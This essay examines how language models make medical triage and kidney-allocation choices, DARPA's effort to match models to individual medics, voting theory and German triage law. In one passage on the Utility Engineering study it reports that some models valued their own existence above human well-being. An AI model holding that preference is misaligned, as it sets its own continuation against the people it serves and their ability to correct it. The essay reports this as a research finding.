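*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with people in earlier kidney surveys. One comparison reused the eight invented patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. As a group, the people in that survey put the most weight on age, but drinking and cancer together outweighed it. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

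These choices look like lexical orderings, though a weighted score with a large enough weight on age or drinking would produce the same ones. For these four models, the other two criteria together never outweighed the favoured one, whereas for the public they did. Testing each criterion separately would not have revealed this difference. When nothing else differed, most models matched the majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they were less reliable about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

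The models also disagreed with people more often when comparisons were difficult. When one patient was better on every criterion, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In cases designed to divide opinion, most models often chose the patient whom most people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. A patient's dependents or drinking habits were also less likely to outweigh a record of serious crime in the models' choices than in people's.

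Answers varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. Across 14 comparisons, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority's choice. The researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, and only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual choice. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, although people often did. Rewording the coin-flip option, for example as "I need more information", made some difference for a few models, but indecision remained rare.

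Further training on human choices only partly helped. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. In a version that allowed coin flips, the models learned to use them, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

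Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found the opposite tendency in 12 newer models, seven of them tested with reasoning both on and off. In the study's scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has never done anything to harm their health, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or took drugs and has since stopped. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest chose to decide at random. The models chose A only 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most of them nearly always decided at random.

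The models did not excuse Patient B's behaviour. In a related set of cases, people rated the patient's responsibility for it at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. But the models rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. In their written reasoning, the models usually acknowledged that Patient B was responsible, then cited fairness or equal treatment as the reason not to act on it. This reasoning may not fully reflect what produced the choice, but it is consistent with the ratings.

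Hosseini and colleagues checked whether wording explained the difference from the earlier coin-flip result. When they replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin", the models still preferred the random option. The researchers suggest the difference came from the design of their cases, in which the two patients were medically equal and differed only in B's past behaviour. In the earlier study, a heavy drinker might also have had a worse prognosis after a transplant, and the older models may have favoured light drinkers mainly for that reason, as some people do. But the two studies tested different models, so they can't settle this.

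The newer models treated ignorance as an excuse. When Patient B had no easy way of knowing the risk, models without reasoning chose A 12.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% when B had known. People's answers barely changed. The models generally preferred to leave the choice to chance, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of its answers.

### Equal shares for people with rare diseases

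A preference for equal treatment also appeared in cases about rare diseases, where one patient's treatment can cost more than $2 million. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 forced choices between two defensible next steps. Each step represented one of the four principles of medical ethics, but the models were not told which. Every model chose justice at a higher rate than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option.

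The researchers then divided justice into four kinds: putting the greatest need first, correcting unequal access, sharing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. Equal sharing was the most common of the models' choices for justice, with need and access less common. They conclude that the models may give too little weight to how ill a patient is.

That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers defined equality. Under their definition, equality concerns whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model's rejection of a $2 million treatment could reflect a priority on equal shares, or on doing the most good for other patients with the same money. The models answered with a single letter, so their choices don't distinguish between these priorities.

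The choices also varied with who was said to be making the decision. When autonomy was an option, the odds that the GPT models chose it were 5.7 times as high for an individual decision-maker as for a committee. For beneficence, the odds were 4.2 times as high. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. It could matter in practice because a hospital committee and a patient might get different advice about the same treatment.

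However, the study did not take the same case and change only the decision-maker. In the justice comparison, 324 answers came from committee cases, 27 from medical team cases and 6 from individual cases, so a model choosing for an individual seldom had justice as the alternative. Since the models preferred justice to autonomy but autonomy to beneficence, some of the shift could come from the options they were given. Rewriting each case to put a committee, a doctor and a patient in charge in turn would show how much of the shift remains.

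### Changing a patient's sex and race

In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for bias by changing one fact at a time. They made 12 versions of each emergency department record, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and kept the medical facts the same. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet then gave each version a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

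The largest differences came from GPT-4o-mini when it answered directly. On average, it rated white men about two-thirds of a level less urgent than Native Hawaiian women (3.05 versus 2.38). Asking it to reason step by step shrank the widest gap between any two groups to about a quarter of a level. A model built for reasoning, o3-mini, showed no statistically significant difference.

The least favoured group varied between models in Lee and colleagues' results, although they write that it was white men in every model. When answering directly, GPT-4o rated American Indian patients of both sexes least urgent on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rated Black men least urgent on average. Some differences were also tiny. Race had a statistically significant effect on Llama 3.1 70B's answers, but its group averages all fell within 0.06 of an urgency level. The results show that sex and race could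 change some older models' answers even when the medical details stayed the same. They don't show an order of preference shared by all the models, and they may not apply to current models.

### Are these stable values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Each outcome x then got an average value μ and a variance σ² that reflects how much the answers vary:

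P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns the result into a probability. For example, if x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, a model should choose x about 76% of the time.

If a model's answers fit this formula well, they can be placed on a single scale. A cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, is a sign that they can't. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models got larger, falling below 1% in the largest. They also report disturbing values, including cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being.

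The absence of cycles is good evidence that the answers are not random but weaker evidence of values, because a program that always chose the outcome with the longer description would produce no cycles either. Combining the answers from both orders can also hide a bias toward one position. A model that always chose the first option would split evenly between x and y, and the method would record it as indifferent.

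Critics emphasise that models' answers can depend heavily on wording. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Schröder and co-authors, who found that minor changes to a prompt could substantially alter answers, even in models trained to imitate human judgments. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, models were much less willing to say that Patient B was "at fault" for missing out on the kidney than that B was "responsible" for it, while people treated the two questions alike. But the models still preferred the random option when it was reworded.

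People's answers also shift with wording and over time, as the kidney surveys showed, and we don't usually conclude that people have no values. A model that changes its cost ratio when told to may still have stable priorities, just as a nurse may when she follows a new protocol. The stronger evidence against stability is that the ratio also changed with the reasoning level when nobody had mentioned priorities. A hospital that moved the same model to a cheaper reasoning level could change how many emergencies it misses without anyone having decided to accept that change.

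## Can a system be matched to a particular medic's priorities?

In the Moment, a research programme DARPA announced in March 2022, tries to copy a person's priorities into a model. The researchers measure how a medic makes hard triage choices, adjust a model to choose the same way, and then test whether the medic would hand decisions over to it.

### Why copy one person?

Developers normally test a model against correct answers. DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions that trusted experts disagree about and that, in the agency's view, have no correct answer. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, borrowed a different test from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare the software's outline with the range of outlines that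 experts draw. If the software's outline usually falls within that range, they rate the software as comparable to a human.

The comparison with triage is imperfect because an organ has an edge even if the scan is too blurred to show it, whereas better images would not settle whether a soldier's claim is stronger than a prisoner's. A test of this kind can also reward a shared prejudice. If every expert in the group favours their own unit, an impartial model will look like the outlier. The group could also be very small, since DARPA expected only three to five trusted decision-makers for its evaluations.

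DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), gives two examples of what the research might lead to. In one, soldiers with little medical training use software modelled on a group of highly experienced triage officers, who don't have to agree with one another. In the other, developers tune the software to the commander of a combat support hospital, perhaps a colonel who trained as a trauma surgeon. The programme's first phase was to match a model to a group, and the second was to match it to an individual.

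DARPA had two main reasons for wanting systems that could match an individual. The first was that the army would probably hold the hospital's commander responsible for every decision made there, including the software's. DARPA wanted the software to work "human-off-the-loop", with nobody approving each decision, and reasoned that a commander would accept this only if the software decided very much as she would.

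The second reason is that military priorities change. A commander's aims differ between missions and can change during one. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, can fix the value of each risk in advance because the rules of the road stay much the same from day to day. This is a good reason to make the software adjustable, but not necessarily to adjust it to one person, since headquarters could send the same new settings to every hospital.

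Turek also doubted that developers could get the priorities from large collections of past decisions. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), he said that difficult triage decisions would "likely require approaches that do not rely primarily on training data", because approaches that do can be brittle. This objection was practical and separate from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The systems that followed only partly fit his prediction. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. One retrieves previous triage decisions and adapts them to the new case. The other is a language model already trained on enormous amounts of text, but developers set its priorities with written prompts and selected cases.

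### Measuring a medic

A decision-maker attribute is a measured tendency of a person who decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define two that bear directly on whose claim comes first:

- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone gives priority to patients connected with their own military unit.
- *Merit focus* is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.

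McVay leads the programme's evaluation team, which also measures how much medics prioritise their own safety and how readily they leave current patients to search for others.

An earlier set of attributes included fairness, which Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) define in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* as treating people the same way, whatever their group, identity or past actions. By that definition, a medic with a strong affiliation focus or merit focus is unfair.

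Researchers measure attributes with probes, which are test questions about invented casualties. To measure merit focus, they might ask a medic whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. To measure affiliation focus, they might describe an insider, who shares the medic's background, and an outsider, with comparable injuries. Probes with equal injuries can't show how strong the preference is. A medic who always picks the insider may be using affiliation only to break ties, or may be willing to let an outsider die while treating an insider's broken arm. Researchers therefore also need cases in which the outsider is worse hurt, by varying amounts.

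Cohn and colleagues also report that the measurement was difficult, because they had no answer key for which patient should go first and no established one for what a choice reveals about the person who made it. A medic who treats several moderately hurt casualties before one critical casualty may want to save the most lives, or may doubt that the critical one can survive. Cohn and colleagues had experts score the answers and compared the attributes they were measuring with established personality tests.

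The researchers estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, or up to 150 for three scenarios, which is a lot to ask of a working medic. They used about 12 probes per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. To compensate for having fewer probes, they turned each person's answers into a smooth curve by placing a small hump at every observed value and adding the humps together. The curve shows both the average and the spread of a medic's choices, but smoothing six answers does not add the information that another 30 would have provided.

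The researchers then compared the medic's curve with the model's, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If a medic picks the comrade in 80% of cases, the distance is about 0.07 for a model that does so in 50% of cases and about 0.28 for one that does so in 20%.

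A model can match the distribution of a medic's choices and still disagree with the medic on individual cases. For example, if the medic picks the comrade in the first six of ten cases and the model picks the comrade in the last six, both do so 60% of the time. The divergence between their distributions is 0, but they disagree on eight of the ten cases.

Cohn and colleagues also assume that each attribute is a stable trait, even when behaviour changes. A medic who cares most about the number of lives saved might start with the casualties who have the best chances, then turn to the most critical once enough others are safe. Cohn and colleagues would treat both choices as expressions of the same value. That may be right, but researchers need to specify in advance which changes are consistent with the trait. Otherwise, no set of answers could show that a medic lacks it.

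### Setting a language model to a profile

Hu and colleagues published the first triage data set for this work in 2024. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios covering six attributes, including 12 scenarios on moral desert (rewarding good conduct and penalising bad) and six on fairness. Each scenario's writer labelled the choices as high or low on the attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. Good results on this test therefore show that a model can follow the scenario writers' idea of fairness, but not that it can reproduce a real medic's choices.

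Because little triage data was available for training, the researchers relied on prompts that each defined an attribute and described how a person high or low in it would behave. To make the answers more consistent, they ran the model five times with the high prompt and five times with the low one, and counted each answer from the prompt opposite the target as a vote against the chosen option. If the target is high and an option gets four votes under the high prompt and one under the low prompt, its score is 4 − 1 = 3.

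Without instruction, the largest model tested, Llama 2 13B, matched high targets 49% of the time and low targets 51%. The prompts raised these figures to 80% and 76%, and the extra votes raised them to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B hardly improved. These are small models by current standards, so the results matter mainly as an early demonstration that a written description can change a model's priorities.

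*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) compares newer models and methods on the same 62 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target.

| Model | Average of six attributes | Fairness | Moral desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 75.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 65.7 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, prompted | 75.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
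| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 74.1 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Kaleido-XXL | 82.6 | 50.0 | 87.5 |

Without a target, the first four models averaged between 48.6% and 50%. A model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low is right half the time. Kaleido-XXL, which estimates which values are relevant to a choice and whether the choice supports them, had the best average but scored no higher than 50% on fairness. Fairness had only six scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so a single answer changes that score by about eight percentage points.

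In one of the scenarios, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no target set, Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers gave it a target of high moral desert, it chose the other person and cited that person's greater "moral merit". The system did what they asked, but its measured accuracy on that target improved because it stopped going by medical need.

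Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, reported frequent labelling errors in the original data set, so they corrected it and expanded it to 200 cases. They also found that models were much worse at matching low targets than high ones. When GPT-4o answered each question three times and the most common answer was used, it matched 89% of high targets but only 49.5% of low ones. Their own method, which has the model list the relevant facts and score each option before choosing, raised the match rate for low targets to 68%.

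A medic who favours comrades is low in fairness but high in affiliation focus, so a developer could describe the same medic to a model using either attribute. If models resist instructions to be less fair but readily follow instructions to be more loyal, the developer's choice of attribute could affect which patient is treated first.

Another method separates the judgment about the options from the choice of priorities. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a language model sees a few worked examples and estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each option expresses each attribute. Software then picks the option closest to the target profile. The model has to make its estimates only once, and the software can reuse them for any number of people. The published tests used general benchmarks instead of triage, but an invented case shows how it might work for a medic with an affiliation focus of 0.7:

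| Injuries | Score for "comrade first" | Score for "stranger first" | Closer to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.6 | 0.2 | Comrade first |
| Stranger much worse | 1.0 | 0.5 | Stranger first |

Like the weight w in the earlier scores, the target favours the comrade only up to a point, which depends on the model's estimates. If a different model gave "comrade first" a score of 0.8 in the second row, the same medic's profile would put the comrade ahead of the dying stranger. With a cost ratio like those Yamin and colleagues put in their prompts, the user at least states what they are willing to trade, whereas 0.7 has no fixed meaning in lives or injuries.

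### Would the medic delegate?

The programme had no correct answers to test against, so it measured success partly by trust, which Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a system. He contrasts the programme's focus on human attributes with the more usual focus on technical performance, such as error rates.

The first results were disappointing. Cohn and colleagues assessed how much 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, valued saving the most lives and how much they valued patients' quality of life afterwards. Participants saw decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them. How closely the decisions matched their own values did not significantly predict how much they trusted the decision-maker.

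The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added a severity score for each casualty, and repeated the experiment. This time a closer match predicted trust for the attribute about saving lives, but not for the one about quality of life. They then rescored the answers, using a separate group's responses to work out what each choice indicated, and a closer match predicted trust for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but they developed it after the old scoring had failed for one attribute, so the improvement needs confirmation with new participants.

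McVay and colleagues report clearer results from 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii. The researchers measured each person's attributes, then showed them decisions by three systems: one with a similar profile, one with a very different profile, and a baseline with no profile. The correlation between how closely a system matched a participant and how much the participant trusted it was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

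A correlation of 0.22 is weak, and means that the match accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, even though the researchers deliberately included both very similar and very different systems. The 85% figure is compatible with this weak correlation. Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones, which weakens a correlation across people but doesn't affect a direct choice between two systems. A small preference can also decide a forced choice nearly every time. Preferring one system to another doesn't mean being willing to let either treat casualties unsupervised.

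The choices seem to reflect more than how people answer written questions. McVay and colleagues also put participants in virtual-reality emergencies, where they could move around and treat casualties freely. The attributes measured earlier predicted the order in which participants treated patients and whom they evacuated. This test is closer to field conditions than a questionnaire, though participants still knew the casualties weren't real.

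The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants had to decide whether to delegate to an unseen "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The findings were not yet available when Dstl described the trials in March 2026.

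People without medical expertise can trust a system partly because it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations helped most when the AI already agreed with the participant. The participants had little basis for knowing whether they or the AI were right, so two novices with opposite views could each trust a system that agreed with them, even if it was wrong.

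### Copying a medic who favours comrades

Suppose a medic would operate on a comrade before a prisoner who needs surgery more urgently. A system perfectly matched to that medic would also put the comrade first, which would breach the Geneva Conventions' rule that only urgent medical reasons justify priority. It would still score perfectly on alignment with the medic, who would probably trust it.

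Copying a medic's choices could also turn an occasional lapse into a routine. One of the French doctors in the Sahel expected to put a compatriot first partly because of how the other soldiers would react. Software doesn't face that pressure, but if developers matched it to the choices he made under pressure, it would repeat them for every patient, even when no comrades were watching.

Cohn and colleagues warn that a system matched to someone with a strong concern for quality of life might give severely disabled patients lower priority. They argue that personal profiles should complement military doctrine without overriding it. One way to do this would be a lexical ordering, which ranks patients by medical need and uses the profile only to break ties.

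This safeguard would worsen the match for the medics who most need the safeguard. In a test of 40 cases, each with a comrade and a stranger, the comrade might be more badly hurt in 20, the two equally hurt in 10, and the stranger more badly hurt in 10. A medic who always favours comrades would agree with a fully matched system in all 40 cases, but with the restricted system in only 30. If the programme's results hold, that medic would tend to trust the restricted system less, although only that system follows the law. Developers who tried to maximise trust would therefore have a reason to loosen the restriction.

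Trust based on shared priorities can also be misplaced if the system's medical judgement is poor. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational decision to delegate must weigh how well a system's values match the user's against how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do. A system might share a surgeon's priorities exactly but fail to recognise internal bleeding. She might do better with one that judges injuries more accurately, even if its priorities differ slightly from hers. Participants in the experiments by Cohn and colleagues saw only the system's decisions, with no explanation, so they had limited means of detecting such a weakness.

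In 2024, the programme had still not settled whether a system should share a person's values at all. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) asks whether it matters that AI reflects trustworthy people's morals and, if so, which characteristics matter most. A year later, in a call for further research by small businesses, DARPA (2025) wrote that "We need to understand what to align to" and sought attributes that predict trust. Loyalty to one's own unit could easily be one of them, because medics depend on their comrades for protection and may well prefer a system that would treat those comrades first.

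## Whose priorities should the system follow, and who decides?

A hospital's staff, funders and patients rank priorities differently. Even if researchers knew each ranking exactly, the hospital would still have to combine them or choose between them for any shared system. DARPA's programme avoids this problem by fitting software to one medic.

### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose the people with a say over the soldier A, the civilian B and the enemy prisoner C split into three equal groups:

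| Share of the group | Rule they hold | Order of surgery |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Greatest gain from immediate care | C, B, A |
| One third | Own force first, then greatest gain | A, C, B |
| One third | Civilians, then own force, then enemy | B, A, C |

Two thirds put C before B, two thirds put B before A, and two thirds put A before C. Each person's own ranking is consistent, but whatever order the surgeon follows, a two-thirds majority will object to part of it. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

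In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If people vote on A against B first, B wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, A is the final winner, and if they start with A against C, B is. A programmer whose software compares casualties two at a time may be setting such an order without knowing it.

Cycles don't have to be common. If everyone in a large group picked one of the six possible orders at random, the majority's preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. Real opinions aren't random, and if a group broadly agrees, its majority preferences will usually form a consistent order.

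### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a hospital wants a rule that turns its staff's rankings of three or more patients into one ranking for the whole group, and it sets four conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone puts B before A, so does the group.
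- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all four. Majority voting fails the first. A points system, with 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, fails the third. If three people rank the soldier first, the civilian second and the prisoner third, and two people rank the civilian first, the prisoner second and the soldier third, then the civilian gets 7 points, the soldier 6 and the prisoner 2, so the civilian goes first. If a helicopter then takes the prisoner away, the soldier goes ahead of the civilian by three votes to two, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

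The theorem applies to committees as much as to computers, so it isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. It also doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary. With only two patients, a majority vote meets all the conditions. A group can also avoid the problem if its members disagree in an orderly enough way. For example, five officers might disagree only about w, the bonus for belonging to their own force, with preferred values of 0, 0.1, 0.38, 0.5 and 1.2. If each officer likes a value less the further it is from her own, the middle value, 0.38, beats any other in a majority vote and gives the order C, A, B. The three groups in the cycle can't settle their dispute this way, because one of them wants a bonus for civilians, which w doesn't cover.

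Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone feels. A rule that adds up strengths of preference can satisfy versions of all four conditions, but someone has to decide how the strength of one person's preference compares with another's.

### Letting a model vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed having software hold the vote. They used answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, the website where people choose whom a driverless car should spare. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) divides the scheme into two steps. In the learning step, a program models each person's preferences. In the aggregation step, when a dilemma comes up, a voting rule combines the modelled preferences into one decision. Nobody has to vote at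 that point, and the software can handle cases that no respondent saw.

To make this fast enough for a car, Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's estimated weights into a single set. They justified the shortcut with a property they call swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts the first option higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. In their averaged model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, and many familiar voting rules would choose it. In the cycle of A, B and C, no casualty swap-dominates any other. The averaged model avoids this problem because it gives each option a single score, and ranking options by score can't produce a cycle.

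It does this by comparing how strongly people hold their preferences, but as with the kidney scores, it mostly measures how consistent their answers are. A respondent who always spares the younger person therefore shifts the average more than one who usually does, even if the second respondent cares more.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging people's preferences affects minorities. They imagined a population of two groups, each with uniform views, and counted how often the smaller group got its way when the two disagreed. Even when everyone answered honestly, that proportion was lower than the group's share of the population, and it fell further as the groups' views diverged.

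Two invented cases show how averaging people's priorities can affect a minority. Suppose 70% of people rank patients only by urgency and 30% only by time on the waiting list, with both measured from 0 to 1. Averaging their priorities gives urgency a weight of 0.7 and waiting time a weight of 0.3. When the criteria conflict, the minority's patient wins only if the difference in waiting time is more than 7/3 times the difference in urgency. If differences of every size are equally common, that happens in about 21% of disputes. Now suppose 70% favour younger patients and 30% favour older ones just as strongly. The weights partly cancel, leaving a weight of 0.4 in favour of younger patients, so the minority loses every dispute.

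Dishonest answers can make this worse. In the first case, the majority could pretend to count long waits against a patient, with a weight of −3/7. The average weight on waiting would then be 0.7 × (−3/7) + 0.3 = 0, so the system would rank patients by urgency alone. Feffer and colleagues found that when both groups answer strategically, their answers may never settle, and that whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

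One reply is to replace the average with the median, or middle value, which Feffer and colleagues discuss and which is harder to shift by exaggerating. If the officer who wants w = 1.2 claims to want 12, the average of the five values jumps from about 0.44 to 2.6, but the median stays at 0.38. This works well for one number but less well for several, because combining the medians for each criterion may produce a policy that hardly anyone supports.

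Another option is to choose one person at random and follow that person's ordering. A 30% minority would then prevail in about 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. Freedman's kidney program similarly draws a set of weights at random for each new donor. She objects to the existing US method, in which a committee sets the weights ad hoc, because it excludes most of the people the exchange serves and still leaves the committee with the problem of representing them. But a random draw gives every view a share of the decisions, including the view that prisoners should wait until last. Proportional influence is much less attractive when some of the views are prejudices than when all of them are defensible.

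The usual protection against a prejudiced majority is to exclude some questions from the vote, as the Geneva rule does for nationality. In software, developers would delete the forbidden criteria before the voting starts, though other fields can still reveal them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Developers who train a model on pooled ratings are already using some voting rule, possibly without knowing which one.

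Votes can also be treated as evidence of the right answer rather than as a way to compromise. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* looks for voting rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate "ground-truth" principle. If such a truth exists, and 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of judging a case correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Voting can therefore make a group more or less accurate than its members, and the vote count doesn't show which has happened.

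### Patients, doctors and commanders

A patient who is already ill has the most at stake and is usually the worst judge of her own priority, since nearly everyone would put themselves first. Members of the public can choose a rule before they know who will need it. Awad and colleagues list three dangers in asking them: irrelevant factors may sway them, a majority may systematically disadvantage a minority, and they may know too little about the subject. Awad and colleagues still follow the philosopher John Dewey, who thought the public could contribute usefully if someone explained the issues to them clearly. In their scheme, a program turns the public's answers into a short written policy as well as code. Officials can read and discuss the policy, which they can't do with a million averaged weights.

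Doctors tend to think they should make triage decisions. All 26 German physicians interviewed by Seelig and colleagues said that medical professionals should have the final say, although patients could still refuse treatment. They reasoned that an individual patient doesn't know how many others need help, what supplies are left and who is likely to benefit.

Doctors' medical knowledge is a good reason to let them forecast patients' chances of survival. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how to weigh a small chance of saving one person against a large chance of saving another. One military physician said that for most of his colleagues, justice meant giving priority to people with a fair chance of survival, and that some politicians might have a different sense of justice. He may be right, but medical knowledge doesn't make the doctors' sense of justice better than the politicians'.

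Still, doctors have to carry out the rule, and they are responsible to the patient in front of them. If they find the rule indefensible, they will probably not follow it on a crowded night, just as US transplant staff bypassed the ranked list for lungs. Medical staff should therefore have a large part in writing the rule, even if they don't decide it alone.

A commander has authority over the soldiers in her hospital and answers to a government for how she uses it. Only soldier A belongs to that chain of command. Civilian B and prisoner C had no part in choosing the commander or the parliament that oversees her, and surveying the commander's own public would leave them out too. A treaty between states represents them better, because the prisoner's country and the civilian's may both have signed it. This is a reason for the Geneva rule to limit what commanders can decide, whether or not impartial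 care helps win wars.

### Who decides in Germany?

Germany has spent several years disputing who may write a triage rule. In the COVID-19 pandemic, no law determined who would get an intensive-care bed if the beds ran out, though medical societies had issued recommendations. Nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the state had failed to protect them from discrimination, and the court issued its order on 16 December 2021. Most of them needed help in daily life because of severe disabilities.

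The court agreed with them in *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021). The recommendations stated that disability must not affect priority, but they also counted other serious illnesses and frailty against a patient. The court thought doctors might confuse these with disability or assume that disabled people generally have poor prospects. Experts had told the judges that medical professionals often misjudge disabled people's lives and may stereotype them unconsciously. The court concluded that the legislature had to act because lives were at stake and the patients could not protect themselves.

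The court left the legislature considerable freedom over how to act. The legislature could set criteria, require several people to take each decision, require written records, or improve training. The court held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but does not forbid criteria for allocating scarce treatment. It limited those criteria by holding that doctors should consider only a patient's short-term chance of surviving the acute illness. It left the medical evaluation of each case to the attending doctors, a division close to the one between setting priorities and predicting outcomes.

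Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect on 14 December 2022. The Library of Congress, in *Germany* (2025), summarises its main rules, which applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease:

- Doctors had to allocate intensive care by the current, short-term chance of survival alone, and could not consider disability, age or frailty as such.
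- They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.
- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

Choosing the first rule meant choosing between priorities, because ranking A, B and C by their chances with surgery reverses the "greatest gain" order.

Doctors objected most to the second rule. Under this ban, a patient with a 10% chance of survival keeps the ventilator even if a new arrival would have a 70% chance. Parliament wanted to spare patients the fear of losing treatment that had already begun. All the physicians in Seelig and colleagues' study thought doctors should be able to stop treatment in an extreme shortage, because otherwise it would go to whoever came first. They insisted that doctors should base the decision on an assessment of each patient, not a comparison between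 two. Germany had no such withdrawals of treatment during the pandemic, so these views had not been tested in practice.

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of the Marburger Bund, the doctors' union. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, the Constitutional Court declared section 5c void. The law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession without a valid legal basis, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The rules dealt with the consequences of a pandemic instead of fighting the pandemic itself, so the power to make them belonged to Germany's 16 states. The complaint about freedom of conscience failed because the doctors had described their work only in general terms. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to strike down the law.

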